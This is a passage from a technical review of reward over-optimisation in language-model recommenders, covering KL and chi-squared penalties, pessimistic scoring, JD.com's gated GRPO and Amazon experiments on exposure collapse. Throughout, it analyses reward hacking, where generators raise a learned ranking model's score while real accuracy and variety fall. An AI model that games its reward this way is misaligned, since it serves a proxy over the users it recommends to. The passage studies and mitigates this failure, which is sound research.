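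Gao and colleagues also found that a KL penalty acted much like stopping early. At a given KL divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. When Fu and colleagues raised the penalty's weight, β, from 0.01 to 0.1, the win rate improved and the proxy reward fell. A later section considers whether a tenfold increase helps a recommender.

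A KL penalty also does little to discourage rare outputs. Suppose the reference model recommends an item once in a million times, and training raises this to once in a hundred. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, compared with 1.84 for taking the best of 16 samples. If the item scores 100, this adds 1 to the average score. Raising the probability of an item that scores 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in 10,000 also adds 1, with a KL divergence of about 0.002.

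Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, meaning that the probability of ever higher scores falls slowly, a generator can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from that model. They call this catastrophic Goodhart because the true value need not be any better than before training. The proof shows that such generators exist, but not that training will find them. When they examined two open reward models for chatbots, the scores looked light-tailed. A chatbot that used the best adversarial output they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

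Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of value, and value has no upper bound, relaxing the penalty makes true value rise without limit. But real errors probably aren't independent. For example, a score might be exact for items more than one standard deviation from average in value, and have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 for the middling items in between. The errors average zero at every level of value, but items that score 2 are worth 0.88 on average and items that score 4 only 0.29, because nearly all the items that score 4 are middling ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues suspect that some dependence like this explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall.

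Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalising the chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead, which grows much faster when a rare output becomes common. For the item that goes from one in a million to one in a hundred, it is about 100. They also prove a guarantee for any proxy that has a correlation r with true reward under the base policy:

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. If r is 0.8, the proxy rises by 1, and χ² is 1, then true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound falls to −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. With the same proxy gain and r at 0.3, a χ² of 1.1 is enough to remove the guarantee. The bound is cautious because it covers the worst case. For the best of 16 in the first example, it allows a loss of 0.2, although the real gain is 1.25. A platform also can't calculate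 the bound without knowing r, which requires some measurement of true reward.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' chatbot experiment, the true reward was 16.37 before training and 9.16 after training with no penalty for departing from the base policy. It reached 16.81 with the best KL penalty and 16.94 with the best χ² penalty, so using either penalty mattered far more than the choice between them. But in a simulation of insulin dosing, penalising changes to each action did not improve on the base policy. Small changes to each dose added up to dangerous glucose levels, and only penalties on the resulting states helped. Similar drift could build up over a long session if a recommender treats each recommendation separately.

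A penalty measures distance from the reference model, which can differ from distance from the data. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) analyse a case with three choices. The data cover the best choice well but include only one comparison involving a poor one. If the two differ in true reward by 1, the poor choice has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. Rashidinejad and Tian prove that several standard methods of learning from preferences then have at least about a 10% chance of producing a clearly worse policy, however much data there is on the other choices. This can happen even when the policy has barely moved from its starting point. In the reverse error, one unlucky comparison turns a good initial model away from its best choice.

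Keeping a language-model recommender close to its reference model can stop it from suggesting strange items, but it doesn't reduce the reward for viewing that users didn't want, because the reference model learned from that viewing too.

### Pessimistic scoring

Recommendation researchers met this problem before they began using language models. If 1,000 items all have a true click rate of 2% and each is shown 50 times, there is a 96% chance that at least one gets five or more clicks, which gives it an estimated rate of at least 10%. Each item's estimate is unbiased, but the largest of the 1,000 is almost certain to be too high. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse.

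Jeunen and Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, respond by subtracting a margin for uncertainty from each item's score:

pessimistic score = estimate − c × (standard deviation of the estimate)

Suppose item A has 100 clicks in 2,000 showings and item B has 2 clicks in 20. Their estimated click rates are 5% and 10%, so a system that ranks by estimated click rate recommends B. The standard errors are about 0.5 and 6.7 percentage points. Subtracting one standard error from each estimate (c = 1) gives scores of 4.5% and 3.3%, so a system that ranks by these scores recommends A.

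Jeunen and Goethals use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that shrinks its coefficients toward zero. It has exact formulas for the estimate and its uncertainty, which grows for items unlike those in the log. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) describes their comparison of pessimistic systems, which acted on the lower bounds of the estimates, with systems that acted on the estimates themselves. Pessimism improved recommendations in a wide range of simulations, most of all when the old system had randomised little, when training data were scarce and when there were many items to choose from. Training a generator on a platform's logs often involves all three conditions, but the evidence comes from simulated users and a simple model. Large neural ranking models have no such exact formula for uncertainty.

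*Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) extends the method from single recommendations to ranked lists. It argues for caution because a system that learns only from old logs cannot correct itself as it goes. A system that keeps learning from live users has reason to try uncertain items instead, since it can learn from failures. Like other cautious estimates, pessimistic scores also hold back new items, which have the widest margins of error.

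With GRPO, the margin must differ between items, because a uniform margin cancels out within the group. Pessimism addresses only uncertainty about the recorded response, so it does not correct for click-bait that people reliably click on.

### A finite catalogue, and little data on each user

A catalogue limits how badly a generator can go wrong. Kwa and colleagues put the number of possible outputs in their chatbot tests at more than 10²⁰⁰⁰, far too many to search for errors. Li and colleagues' recommender chooses from 7,819 products. If the starting model gave them all equal probability, even a generator that always proposed the same product would have a KL divergence from it of only 9.0. A developer can also score the whole catalogue for a sample of users and check the highest-scoring products. The catalogue limits the generator only if the system rejects invalid outputs, such as the many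 unusable IDs that OneRec generated at first.

The difficulty is that value differs from user to user, and the log contains little data on each one. A chatbot company can pool its raters' judgements because many people would agree on which of two answers to a factual question is better. But whether someone would enjoy a film is a separate fact for each combination of person and film. Someone with 20 recorded purchases has shown a response to about 0.3% of Li and colleagues' catalogue.

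Aouad and colleagues derived their formula for a simpler setting, but it gives a rough estimate here. If only 20 comparisons bear on a user's tastes, the data support a KL divergence of about log 41, or 3.7. If all 18 billion of Kuaishou's daily training examples did, the figure would be about 24. The actual figure is between these, because a ranking model estimates a user's unknown tastes from other users with similar histories. This works better for common tastes than for unusual ones, so the amount of training that helps most users may be too much for some, and a KL penalty with the same β for everyone doesn't adjust for that.

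The resulting errors are also harder to spot in a recommender than in a chatbot. Over-optimised chatbots often produce rambling or nonsensical text, which anyone can recognise, but an over-optimised recommender can still list real, popular products. A developer who doesn't know the user can't tell from the list that the products don't suit that user.

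## Is the score reliable on the items a generator proposes?

Over-optimisation does harm when training leads the generator to items that the ranking model overrates. In several experiments, generators trained on a ranking model's score became less accurate, in one case less accurate than the ranking model itself. The ranking model's errors do not explain all of this loss. The most direct measurement of the score's reliability on generated candidates comes from JD.com, where a production ranking model ordered the candidates about as well as the generator did, so its scores added almost nothing on average.

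### Less accurate than the reward model

Tan and colleagues compared several rewards on two Amazon datasets, Industrial (3,685 products) and Toys (11,251). They used reinforcement learning to train a language model with half a billion parameters to generate product titles, apparently without supervised fine-tuning first. One reward was SASRec's raw score. Another was the textual similarity between the generated title and the user's actual next item.

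| Source of the recommendations | Industrial HR@10 | Industrial NDCG@10 | Toys HR@10 | Toys NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec ranking the catalogue itself | 0.1088 | 0.0806 | 0.0581 | 0.0374 |
| Generator, SASRec reward | 0.0889 | 0.0414 | 0.0437 | 0.0197 |
| Generator, text-similarity reward | 0.0587 | 0.0394 | 0.0556 | 0.0307 |
| Generator, rule reward | 0.1705 | 0.1220 | 0.1086 | 0.0733 |
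| Generator, rule reward with ranking term | 0.1707 | 0.1256 | 0.1125 | 0.0762 |

During training on the SASRec reward, the reward kept rising even as accuracy fell. The final NDCG@10 on Industrial was about a third of what training on the rule reward achieved. SASRec's own ranking is a fairer benchmark, because the rule reward gives the generator direct information about what each user chose next, while the SASRec reward passes on only what SASRec learned. SASRec's ranking scored almost twice as high as the generator trained on its reward. The generator found most of the items that SASRec would have found but ranked them lower. It had the right item in its top five for 5.4% of test cases, against 9.1% for SASRec.

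Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking, but errors in SASRec's scores can't be the whole explanation. Constrained decoding limited the generator to real titles, and SASRec's own ranking already lists the ten highest-scoring titles for each user, so no generator can get a higher average score than that list. A generator that fully maximised the reward would therefore have recommended much the same items as SASRec, with about the same accuracy. Tan and colleagues' generator stayed well below the maximum, and its score rose in ways that did not involve finding the right items. Some items may score well for nearly everyone, in which case a generator can increase its reward without learning much about individual users.

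The text-similarity reward did even worse on Industrial, although the right item always earns the most. It also gives partial credit, which can favour a safe guess over the likeliest one. Suppose a shopper's next purchase will be safety goggles with probability 0.4, or one of six kinds of glove with probability 0.1 each. Two kinds of glove have a similarity of 0.9, and a glove and the goggles have 0.3. The expected rewards are

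goggles: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58

any one glove: 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.67

The generator learns to recommend a glove, which is exactly right only 10% of the time. The shopper may not mind, so part of the fall in accuracy reflects a different aim rather than a worse recommendation. This explanation fits the SASRec reward less well. SASRec's ideal score rises with the probability that an item comes next, so the highest-scoring item should also be the one most likely to be a hit.

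### Starting point and strength of training

Tan and colleagues' test is severe because a generator that starts without SFT has to learn the whole task from the reward. In *MiniOneRec*, Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025) started after SFT and used Semantic IDs. When they replaced the ranking term in their usual reward with SASRec's raw score, they reported "significant degradation", and the reward again rose as accuracy declined. They plot the result without stating its size, and they offer reward hacking only as a hypothesis. The two studies are also not fully independent, since four researchers worked on both papers and both used the Industrial data.

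The scale of the score may have contributed. Kong and colleagues' description implies that they kept the rule reward of 1 for a hit and added SASRec's score to it. If SASRec's scores for the 16 rollouts had a standard deviation of 2, a hit would add only half a standard deviation, and a modest difference in those scores could outweigh it.

Li and colleagues also started after SFT, and their generator lost much less accuracy. On Beauty with Semantic IDs, HR@10 fell from 0.0851 to 0.0843, well within the noise, and the trained generator still beat SASRec's own ranking (0.0695). On Amazon's sports products, HR@10 fell further, from 0.0473 to 0.0418, but stayed above SASRec's 0.0381.

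Li and colleagues' generator probably kept most of its accuracy because it stayed close to the SFT model, so its small losses are weak evidence that the score was reliable. Their learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was 3 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻⁵ in the other two studies. Tan and colleagues also let the reference model in the KL penalty change with the generator, so the penalty did less to keep the generator near its starting point. The SASRec reward did not improve accuracy on either dataset, whereas the rule reward raised HR@10 to 0.0876 on Beauty and 0.0495 on sports products.

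### The same symptom without a ranking model

Accuracy can also stall while the training objective improves when there is no ranking model at all. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs, each containing an item the user chose and one they did not. The reward is implicit in the language model's own probabilities:

implicit reward = β × log(new probability / reference probability)

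Training widens the margin between the chosen item's reward and the rejected item's. The margin can grow even if the chosen item becomes less likely. Take β = 0.1, and suppose that the chosen item's probability falls from 2% to 1% while the rejected item's falls from 1% to 0.001%. The margin rises from 0 to

0.1 × [log(1/2) − log(1/1000)] = 0.62

The objective has improved, but the model is now half as likely to recommend the right item. The lost probability has gone to other catalogue items, which this pair contained no information about.

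Tan and colleagues trained a version of DPO with three randomly drawn rejected items for each chosen one. On Industrial, the margin and NDCG@10 diverged. On Toys they moved together more closely, but accuracy changed too little to support a firm conclusion. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in LLM-based Recommendation* (ICML 2026) describes the same problem in models trained on preference data and traces it to a common training behaviour. Its proposed method, SIRIUS, adds signals to help the model tell relevant items from irrelevant ones and to keep training from focusing too narrowly on a small set of comparisons. SIRIUS consistently improved recommendations on several benchmarks.

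DPO has no ranking model, so a ranking model's exposure bias cannot cause these failures. A rising reward and a falling hit rate are therefore not enough to show that a ranking model's scores are wrong on the items a generator proposes. Testing whether they are wrong requires comparing the scores with what users did.

### How well a production ranking model orders the candidates

Xu and colleagues made such a comparison at JD.com, using the click prediction of a production ranking model with an AUC of about 0.76. For each case, the generator produced K candidates by beam search. The team sorted them once by the generator's own probabilities and once by the ranking model's scores, then found the position of the true item, the one the user went on to choose, in each order:

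influence = position in the generator's order − position in the ranking model's order

If the true item is 30th in the generator's order and 12th in the ranking model's, the influence is +18, so the ranking model has moved it closer to the top.

Xu and colleagues call a case hard if the generator placed the true item outside the top third of its candidates, and easy otherwise. They also looked at hard cases in which the ranking model separated items well, meaning that it placed the true item in the top third and products generated for other users near the bottom. Their paper doesn't include the rows for easy cases below, but these follow from its other figures.

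| Cases | K | Generator's position | Ranking model's position | Influence | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 15.79 | 15.31 | +0.48 | 100% |
| All | 128 | 35.57 | 35.86 | −0.28 | 100% |
| Hard | 50 | 30.07 | 18.66 | +11.41 | 42.2% |
| Hard | 128 | 77.09 | 46.33 | +30.77 | 33.9% |
| Easy | 50 | 5.4 | 12.9 | −7.5 | 57.8% |
| Easy | 128 | 14.3 | 30.5 | −16.2 | 66.1% |
| Hard, well separated | 50 | – | – | +23.24 | 11.6% |
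| Hard, well separated | 128 | – | – | +59.93 | 13.4% |

Over all cases, the ranking model moved the true item by less than half a place. Its scores were far from random, since a random order of 50 candidates would put the true item at place 25.5 on average. But they were no more informative than the probabilities of the generator they were supposed to improve.

Xu and colleagues suggest that the influence turned negative at 128 candidates because a longer list includes more items unlike those in the ranking model's training data, but their averages give little support for this. The ranking model placed the true item, on average, 28% of the way down the list with 128 candidates, which is slightly better than 31% with 50, but the generator's order improved a little more.

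### How much of the gain comes from choosing the cases

Much of the gain that Xu and colleagues measure from the ranking model on hard cases comes from how they chose those cases. They conclude that the model gives strong guidance on hard cases, and even stronger guidance where it separates items well. But a case counts as hard when the generator ranked the true item low, so almost any other order will rank it higher. Similarly, if a second examiner re-marks the essays that got the lowest marks from the first, the marks will rise on average even if both examiners are equally good.

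With 50 candidates, a random shuffle would move the true item in a hard case from 30.1 to 25.5 on average, an apparent gain of 4.6 places. With 128 candidates, the gain would be 12.6. A ranking model that was equally good overall, but whose mistakes were unrelated to the generator's, would put the true item at its usual average of 15.3, a gain of 14.8 places. The measured gain was smaller, at 11.4, which suggests that the ranking model and the generator tend to make mistakes on the same cases.

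Easy cases show the same effect in reverse, because the generator placed the true item near the top and another order would usually move it down. Xu and colleagues describe the ranking model's influence there as "near-zero or negative", but their figures work out to losses of 7.5 and 16.2 places. On hard cases the ranking model contributed useful information, since it gave the true item an average rank of 18.7, well ahead of the 25.5 expected from a random order. It is equally fair to say that each model corrects some of the other's mistakes.

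Selection accounts for even more of the gain in the well-separated cases. Xu and colleagues kept only cases in which the generator placed the true item outside the top third and the ranking model placed it inside, so the item had to move up in every case. Among random shuffles that put the true item in the top 16 of 50, its average position would be 8.5. That is about 21.6 places better than the generator's average of 30.1, a gain nearly as large as the 23.2 places that Xu and colleagues found. With 128 candidates, the gain would be 55.6 places from random shuffles, compared with the 59.9 they found.

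The share of cases that passed is better evidence. If five products generated for other users are added to the 50 candidates and the true item, a random order would put all five below 45th place only about once in 8,000 tries. But more than a quarter of the hard cases passed the whole test with 50 candidates, so the ranking model can tell one shopper's likely purchases from another's. That is easier than its task as a reward, which is to choose among 50 products that are all plausible for the same shopper.

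The measure also treats the item the shopper chose in the log as the right answer. It presumably covers only cases in which that item was among the candidates, which happened in about 24% of JD.com's test cases with 50 candidates. When the ranking model places another product above the chosen item, the log doesn't record whether the shopper would have preferred that product. The test therefore checks the score of only one candidate in each list, and that candidate probably resembles the ranking model's training data more than the others do, because the shopper chose it. It doesn't check the other 49 scores, which training mostly relies on to adjust the generator.

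### A gate on the reward

Xu and colleagues blame the two faults described earlier: noise on easy cases, and exposure bias toward popular products on some hard ones. Both explanations are plausible, but they did not break their results down by popularity, so the second is untested.

Their remedy, AdaGRPO, keeps supervised training on every case and adds the reward only on some of them:

loss = supervised loss + λ × α × GRPO loss

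Here λ is a fixed weight, and α is a gate that the procedure sets to 0 or 1 for each case, as follows.

1. The generator samples 50 rollouts. The procedure works out how probable the true item is under the generator and ranks it among them.
2. If the true item is in the top 16, the case is easy and α is 0.
3. Otherwise, the ranking model scores the 50 rollouts, the true item and five outputs that the generator produced for other users.
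4. If the true item is in the top 16 by score and all five unrelated outputs fall below 45th place, α is 1. If not, it is 0.

Choosing cases by their outcome is a legitimate way to train, but it exaggerates the ranking model's reliability when used to measure it. The true item is known during training, and the gate restricts the reward to cases where the score agrees with the log. Even in these cases, the gate checks the scores of only six items. The GRPO update then uses the scores of the 50 rollouts, which may contain errors that the check cannot detect.

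The team trained on about 175,000 shopping sequences from one week and tested on the following two weeks. The table gives results after 2,500 training steps. Hallucinated items are presumably IDs that match no product.

| Training | HR@10 | HR@50 | Hallucinated items |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 11.01% | 24.44% | 0.08% |
| GRPO only | 10.39% | 22.49% | 0.89% |
| GRPO and supervised loss, fixed mix | 11.06% | 24.14% | 0.59% |
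| Gate with the difficulty check only | 11.48% | 25.12% | 0.31% |
| Full gate | 11.63% | 25.43% | 0.27% |

GRPO alone raised the average predicted click score of the top ten items from 0.198 to 0.216 but reduced accuracy. Adding supervised training in a fixed mix raised the score to 0.239, higher than training on the reward alone. With the full gate, HR@10 peaked at 12.18% partway through training and then fell to 11.63%, so the gate limited the damage from long training but did not eliminate it.

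These results do not show that the admitted rewards helped. In the table, accuracy rises as the team applies the reward to fewer cases, and it might have risen further with no reward at all. The obvious test is to continue supervised training on the same week of data with α always set to 0. Xu and colleagues compare the gate with the original SFT model but do not report that test, so some or all of the gain over SFT could come from extra supervised training on recent data.

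Their breakdown by difficulty is also inconclusive. They divided the test cases into five equal groups and found that the full gate helped most in the middle groups, as they expected. But the differences from the fixed mix average only 0.05 percentage points across the five groups, while the overall results differ by 0.57 points, so the breakdown leaves most of the improvement unexplained.

Xu and colleagues used a small training set partly to limit reward hacking. When they gave ordinary GRPO more data, the generator exploited faults in the ranking model and HR@10 dropped sharply, and they had no robust remedy. Data from several months also made the results worse, probably because shoppers' interests and the catalogue had changed. Because the published figures come from the small training set, they don't show whether the gate would still work in longer training.

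JD.com also tested two of the generators on live traffic in March. Over 15 days, the fixed mix changed item-page views by +0.09%, click-through rate by −0.09% and time spent by +0.01%, none statistically significant. Over eight days, the full gate raised them by 0.43%, 0.27% and 0.23%, all significant. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the two results directly because the tests ran in different weeks against different versions of the production system. The second test is good evidence that the gated generator increased engagement at JD.com, but it doesn't show how much the ranking model's score contributed.

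Both generators also increased the number of product categories that shoppers saw, by 0.14% for the fixed mix and 0.25% for the full gate. Neither narrowed recommendations to a few categories, although different shoppers could still have seen more of the same products within each category.

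## Why can a personalised reward make recommendations less personal?

JD.com counted only the categories its shoppers saw, but Li and colleagues counted individual products in the Amazon experiment discussed earlier. Their reward, a frozen SASRec model's score, depends on each user's history. SASRec recommends a wide range of products when it ranks the catalogue directly, but generators trained on its scores recommended far fewer different products than before training, partly because some of the score is the same for every user.

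### How far the recommendations narrowed

Li and colleagues used two datasets of Amazon reviews, Beauty, with 7,819 products, and Sports, with 10,052 products and 19,679 test users. For each dataset, they trained one generator that names products by Semantic IDs and another that uses Atomic IDs, which makes four settings. They trained every generator with SFT and then 400 steps of GRPO, and averaged the results after GRPO over three runs.

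Their main measure is the number of different products that appear in first place across all test users. They speak of exposure collapse when this number falls by at least 30% from its level after SFT, which it did in all four settings:

| Setting | After SFT | After training on SASRec's score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, Semantic IDs | 1,317 | 837 | −36% |
| Sports, Semantic IDs | 840 | 169 | −80% |
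| Beauty, Atomic IDs | 857 | 544 | −37% |
| Sports, Atomic IDs | 463 | 168 | −64% |

With Semantic IDs on Sports, each product that was ranked first for any user was ranked first for an average of 116 users, up from 23. The share of the catalogue that appeared in anyone's top ten fell from 26.9% to 15.2%.

The hit rate can hold steady or even rise while fewer different products reach first place. On Beauty with Semantic IDs, HR@10 hardly changed, but 480 products no longer appeared in first place. When Li and colleagues repeated this test with two larger language models, of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, HR@10 rose slightly while the number of first-place products fell by 41% and 23%.

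Users whose hidden item was between the 20th and 80th percentiles of popularity in the catalogue did worse in every setting, which an average also doesn't show. On Sports with Semantic IDs, the generator found the hidden item for about 93 of these 7,563 users after SFT and for about 41 after training on SASRec's score.

SASRec's own recommendations are more varied than the generator's. When SASRec ranked the catalogue for the same users, it put 3,407 different products in first place on Beauty and 1,356 on Sports. The generator therefore did not learn much of the variety in the rankings that its reward came from.

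Reinforcement learning itself can also narrow a model's outputs. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that an output the model already produces slightly more often receives larger updates, so it becomes even more frequent, even when the rewards are equal. Li and colleagues tested for this kind of effect by using random numbers as the reward. At the usual learning rate, the number of different products recommended changed by no more than 21 in any setting. At about three times that rate, the random reward narrowed the Atomic ID generators from 857 products to 793 on Beauty and from 463 to 356 on Sports, but SASRec's score narrowed them to 482 and 133.

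Sinha and colleagues' argument also concerns a single prompt. A generator could settle on one product for each user and still recommend thousands of products overall, if the product differed between users. The number of distinct products recommended falls only when the generator settles on the same ones for many users.

### The part of the score that all users share

To find out why the same products were winning, Li and colleagues split each score in two:

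r(u, i) = m(i) + e(u, i)

Here r(u, i) is SASRec's score for user u and item i. The item mean, m(i), is the item's average score across users' histories, and the residual, e(u, i), is the user's score minus that average. If a shampoo averages 3.0 and scores 3.8 for one user, its residual for that user is +0.8. The team estimated the means by scoring the whole catalogue for 4,000 training histories. Using only 500 gave almost the same results.

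GRPO subtracts the same average from every rollout in a user's group. This does not remove the item mean, so a product with a high item mean keeps its lead over the others.

Li and colleagues then trained separate generators on each component. The table shows the results with Semantic IDs, along with the controls.

| Reward | Beauty: first-place products | Beauty: HR@10 | Sports: first-place products | Sports: HR@10 |
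|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 1,317 | 0.0851 | 840 | 0.0473 |
| Random numbers | 1,313 | 0.0849 | 840 | 0.0476 |
| Rule reward with ranking term | 1,659 | 0.0876 | 788 | 0.0495 |
| SASRec's score | 837 | 0.0843 | 169 | 0.0418 |
| Item mean only | 32 | 0.0318 | 15 | 0.0306 |
| Residual only | 1,830 | 0.0813 | 699 | 0.0433 |

A generator trained on the item mean alone gave 15,750 Beauty users only 32 different first recommendations. Training on the residual alone produced more than twice as many different first recommendations as training on the full score for Beauty, and four times as many for Sports.

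Intermediate mixtures gave intermediate results. On Beauty, doubling the weight of the item mean cut the number of first-place products to 358, and halving it raised the number to 1,349. Correcting only the 1% of products with the highest means (79 on Beauty and 101 on Sports) closed between 27% and 44% of the gap between the full score and the residual. These experiments are good evidence that the item mean contributes to the collapse, but they don't measure how much of the original collapse it caused.

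The item mean is related to popularity, whose origins in the log an earlier section described, but it isn't the same thing. Cheng (2026), in *A Rank-One Popularity Component in Dot-Product Recommender Scores*, proves that the ideal score for a model of SASRec's type, trained to predict the next item from the whole catalogue, is

score = log [P(item | user) / P(item)] + log P(item) + a constant for that user

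The first term measures how strongly the user is associated with the item, and the second is the logarithm of the item's overall popularity. Averaging over users leaves the popularity term unchanged, but the association term doesn't average to zero.

In a hypothetical shop, every user has a 1% chance of buying a hand cream next, while a tenth of users have a 10% chance of buying a beard oil and the rest have a 1 in 100,000 chance. Each product makes up about 1% of purchases, but the item mean, which is the average of log P(item | user) across users, is −4.6 for the hand cream and −10.6 for the beard oil, because the logarithm of a tiny probability is a large negative number. The item mean therefore favours products acceptable to everyone over equally popular products that some people love and others have no use for. In Li and colleagues' data, the logarithm of a product's interaction count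 explains 38% of the variation in item means on Beauty and 67% on Sports.

### Why a generator might play safe

Li and colleagues do not establish why the generator learned so much of the shared part and so little of the personal part. One possibility is that the generator has less information about each user than SASRec does. The example below illustrates this with invented numbers, not results from their study.

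Item A scores 3.0 for everyone. Item B scores 3.4 for half the users and 1.0 for the other half, and item C does the reverse. SASRec can tell the two halves apart, so its own ranking puts B first for one half, C first for the other and A first for nobody. The generator reads the same histories but is less certain. If it gives probability p to this user being in B's half, the expected score of B is

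3.4p + 1.0(1 − p) = 1 + 2.4p

The likelier of B and C earns more than A's 3.0 on average only if p is above 2/2.4, or 83%. If the generator is 80% sure of every user's type, that item earns 2.92 on average, so the generator does best by recommending A to everyone, even though the reward is personalised and contains no errors.

Subtracting each item's mean reward changes the choice. The means are 3.0 for A and 2.2 for B and C, so A's reward becomes 0 for everyone, while B's becomes +1.2 for its own half of users and −1.2 for the other half. B's expected reward is now 2.4p − 1.2, which exceeds A's when p is above 50%.

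Neither threshold is necessarily the right one. An ideal SASRec score is the logarithm of a probability plus a constant, so the chance that an item is the user's next one is proportional to e^score. That makes A's chance proportional to 20.1 and B's to either 30.0 or 2.7, so B is more likely to be a hit when p exceeds 64%. By this standard, the raw score sets the threshold too high, because the logarithm penalises a bad miss heavily, and the residual sets it too low. Keeping half of the item mean would put the threshold at 67%.

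The real generators showed a similar pattern with Semantic IDs. Li and colleagues tried six weights, and removing half of the item mean gave the highest HR@10 on both datasets (0.0850 on Beauty and 0.0456 on Sports), although the top few results on Beauty are too close to tell apart. With Atomic IDs, removing three-quarters or all of the mean worked best.

Another possible reason is that one set of parameters serves every user. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny language model on 64 multiplication problems with a reward that also accepted certain wrong answers. Before training, about 13% of the model's rewarded answers were wrong. When each wrong answer earned a reward on only one problem, this share fell to 2.5%, because updates from the other 63 problems made that answer less likely. When one wrong answer earned a reward on all 64, the share ended at 16%,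 with wide variation between runs. When each problem had its own parameters, the share no longer depended on how many problems accepted the answer.

By analogy, nearly every user's update would push up an item with a high mean, whereas some users' updates would push a niche item up and others would push it down. This is only a suggestion, because a recommender is very different from a multiplication model. If the generator learned the shared part first, stronger training might eventually teach it the rest, but the results show no sign of that. With Atomic IDs on Beauty, raising the learning rate about thirtyfold reduced the number of products that appeared in first place from 776 to 482.

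### Centering and standardization

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose training on the residual, a method they call per-item centering. It requires one pass over a sample of histories before training and leaves the ranking model unchanged. The correction works best when applied from the first step. When the team phased it in, the generators ended up with fewer first-place products than under a constant partial correction of about the same average strength.

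Centering leaves another difference between items in place. Some items' scores vary widely from user to user and others' hardly vary at all. Take a user who likes two items unusually well, each by one standard deviation. If the standard deviations are 3 and 1, the centred rewards are 3 and 1, and GRPO favours the first item although the user stands out equally for both. Per-item standardization divides by the standard deviation as well:

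reward = (r(u, i) − m(i)) / σ(i)

where σ(i) is the standard deviation of the item's score across the sampled users. Both rewards then equal 1. The team set a minimum for σ(i), so that dividing by a tiny number couldn't inflate the reward of an item whose scores hardly vary.

Standardization improved on centering much more on Sports than on Beauty. With Semantic IDs, 1,652 different products appeared in first place on Sports after standardization, compared with 699 after centering and 840 after SFT. Training on SASRec's raw score had shifted the generator toward items whose scores vary widely. Its first-place items averaged the 91st percentile for score spread, up from the 75th after SFT. Centering lowered that average only to the 86th percentile, while standardization lowered it to the 71st. On Beauty, the shift was much smaller and centering had already undone most of it, and standardization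 added fewer than 100 products, for a total of 1,915.

The effect on accuracy varied. On Beauty with Semantic IDs, centering lowered HR@10 from 0.0843 to 0.0813, so about 47 fewer users had their hidden item in the top ten. The difference was statistically significant in all three runs. Standardization lowered HR@10 to 0.0818 overall. It reduced HR@10 from 0.1556 to 0.1416 among users whose hidden item was very popular, but raised it from 0.0315 to 0.0401 among those whose hidden item was of medium popularity.

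In the other three settings, both corrections improved on the raw score. On Sports with Semantic IDs, standardization raised HR@10 from 0.0418 to 0.0464, still below the 0.0473 from SFT alone. On Sports with Atomic IDs, standardization reached 0.0513, above both the raw score (0.0496) and SFT (0.0487).

The rule reward was more accurate than either corrected score in three of the four settings. With Atomic IDs, it also kept more products in first place than either correction did. The comparison with Semantic IDs isn't quite even, because training with the rule reward used a learning rate more than three times as high. Still, the corrections mainly repair damage that the raw score causes, and the experiment gives little reason to prefer a corrected SASRec score to the simpler rule reward.

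### Why a stronger KL penalty barely helped

One possible response to the collapse is to hold the generator closer to the SFT model with a stronger KL penalty. When Li and colleagues raised the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 0.01, the number of different products ranked first rose from 837 to 847 on Beauty and from 169 to 192 on Sports with Semantic IDs. With Atomic IDs, it changed by only one product on each dataset.

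The KL penalty was still very small compared with a typical advantage, which is GRPO's rescaled reward. In a run with Atomic IDs at a low learning rate, the generator's KL divergence from the SFT model on Beauty was 0.47. At a weight of 0.01, the penalty would be 0.0047.

The KL penalty also limits only how far a model moves, not in which direction, a general point made in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026). A generator can therefore stay close to its starting point and still shift towards popular products.

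The model is already biased before reward training begins. After SFT, first-place items on Sports were at the 91st percentile of item means on average, and training on SASRec's score raised this to the 97th. In *Echoes in Filter Bubble*, Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the most popular fifth of items took more than 97% of the places in the recommendation lists of three generative recommenders. For one of these systems, increasing the model from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters did not reduce the bias. A penalty strong enough to stop all change during reward training would still preserve any narrowness SFT had produced.

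A weight of 0.01 tests only a weak penalty, and stronger penalties have had mixed results on other tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried weights up to 0.3 on a language model of the same size. On one task, the outputs stayed about as varied as before training, and solutions remained accurate. On a mathematical task, the model found a correct answer within eight attempts only 21% of the time, compared with 82% for a method that replayed earlier correct solutions. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that chatbots trained on another model's ratings hacked that reward to a similar extent at every weight up to 0.1. A much stronger penalty might therefore prevent exposure collapse in a recommender, but perhaps only by preventing most of the learning.

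Changing how GRPO computes advantages didn't reliably help either. Li and colleagues tried omitting the division by the group's standard deviation and, in a separate test, standardizing each user's scores over the whole catalogue. Both methods rescale scores within one user, so an item that scores well for everyone still scores higher than other items.

A direct penalty on popularity, which subtracted up to 3 points from an item's score according to its popularity percentile, worked better. It raised the number of first-place products to 1,377 on Beauty and 349 on Sports with Semantic IDs, fewer than with centering. But HR@10 on Beauty was 0.0852, about the same as after SFT and higher than with centering, so a platform that cared mainly about accuracy could reasonably choose the popularity penalty there. The penalty would lower the scores of the hand cream and the beard oil equally because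 they are equally popular, whereas centering takes more from the hand cream.

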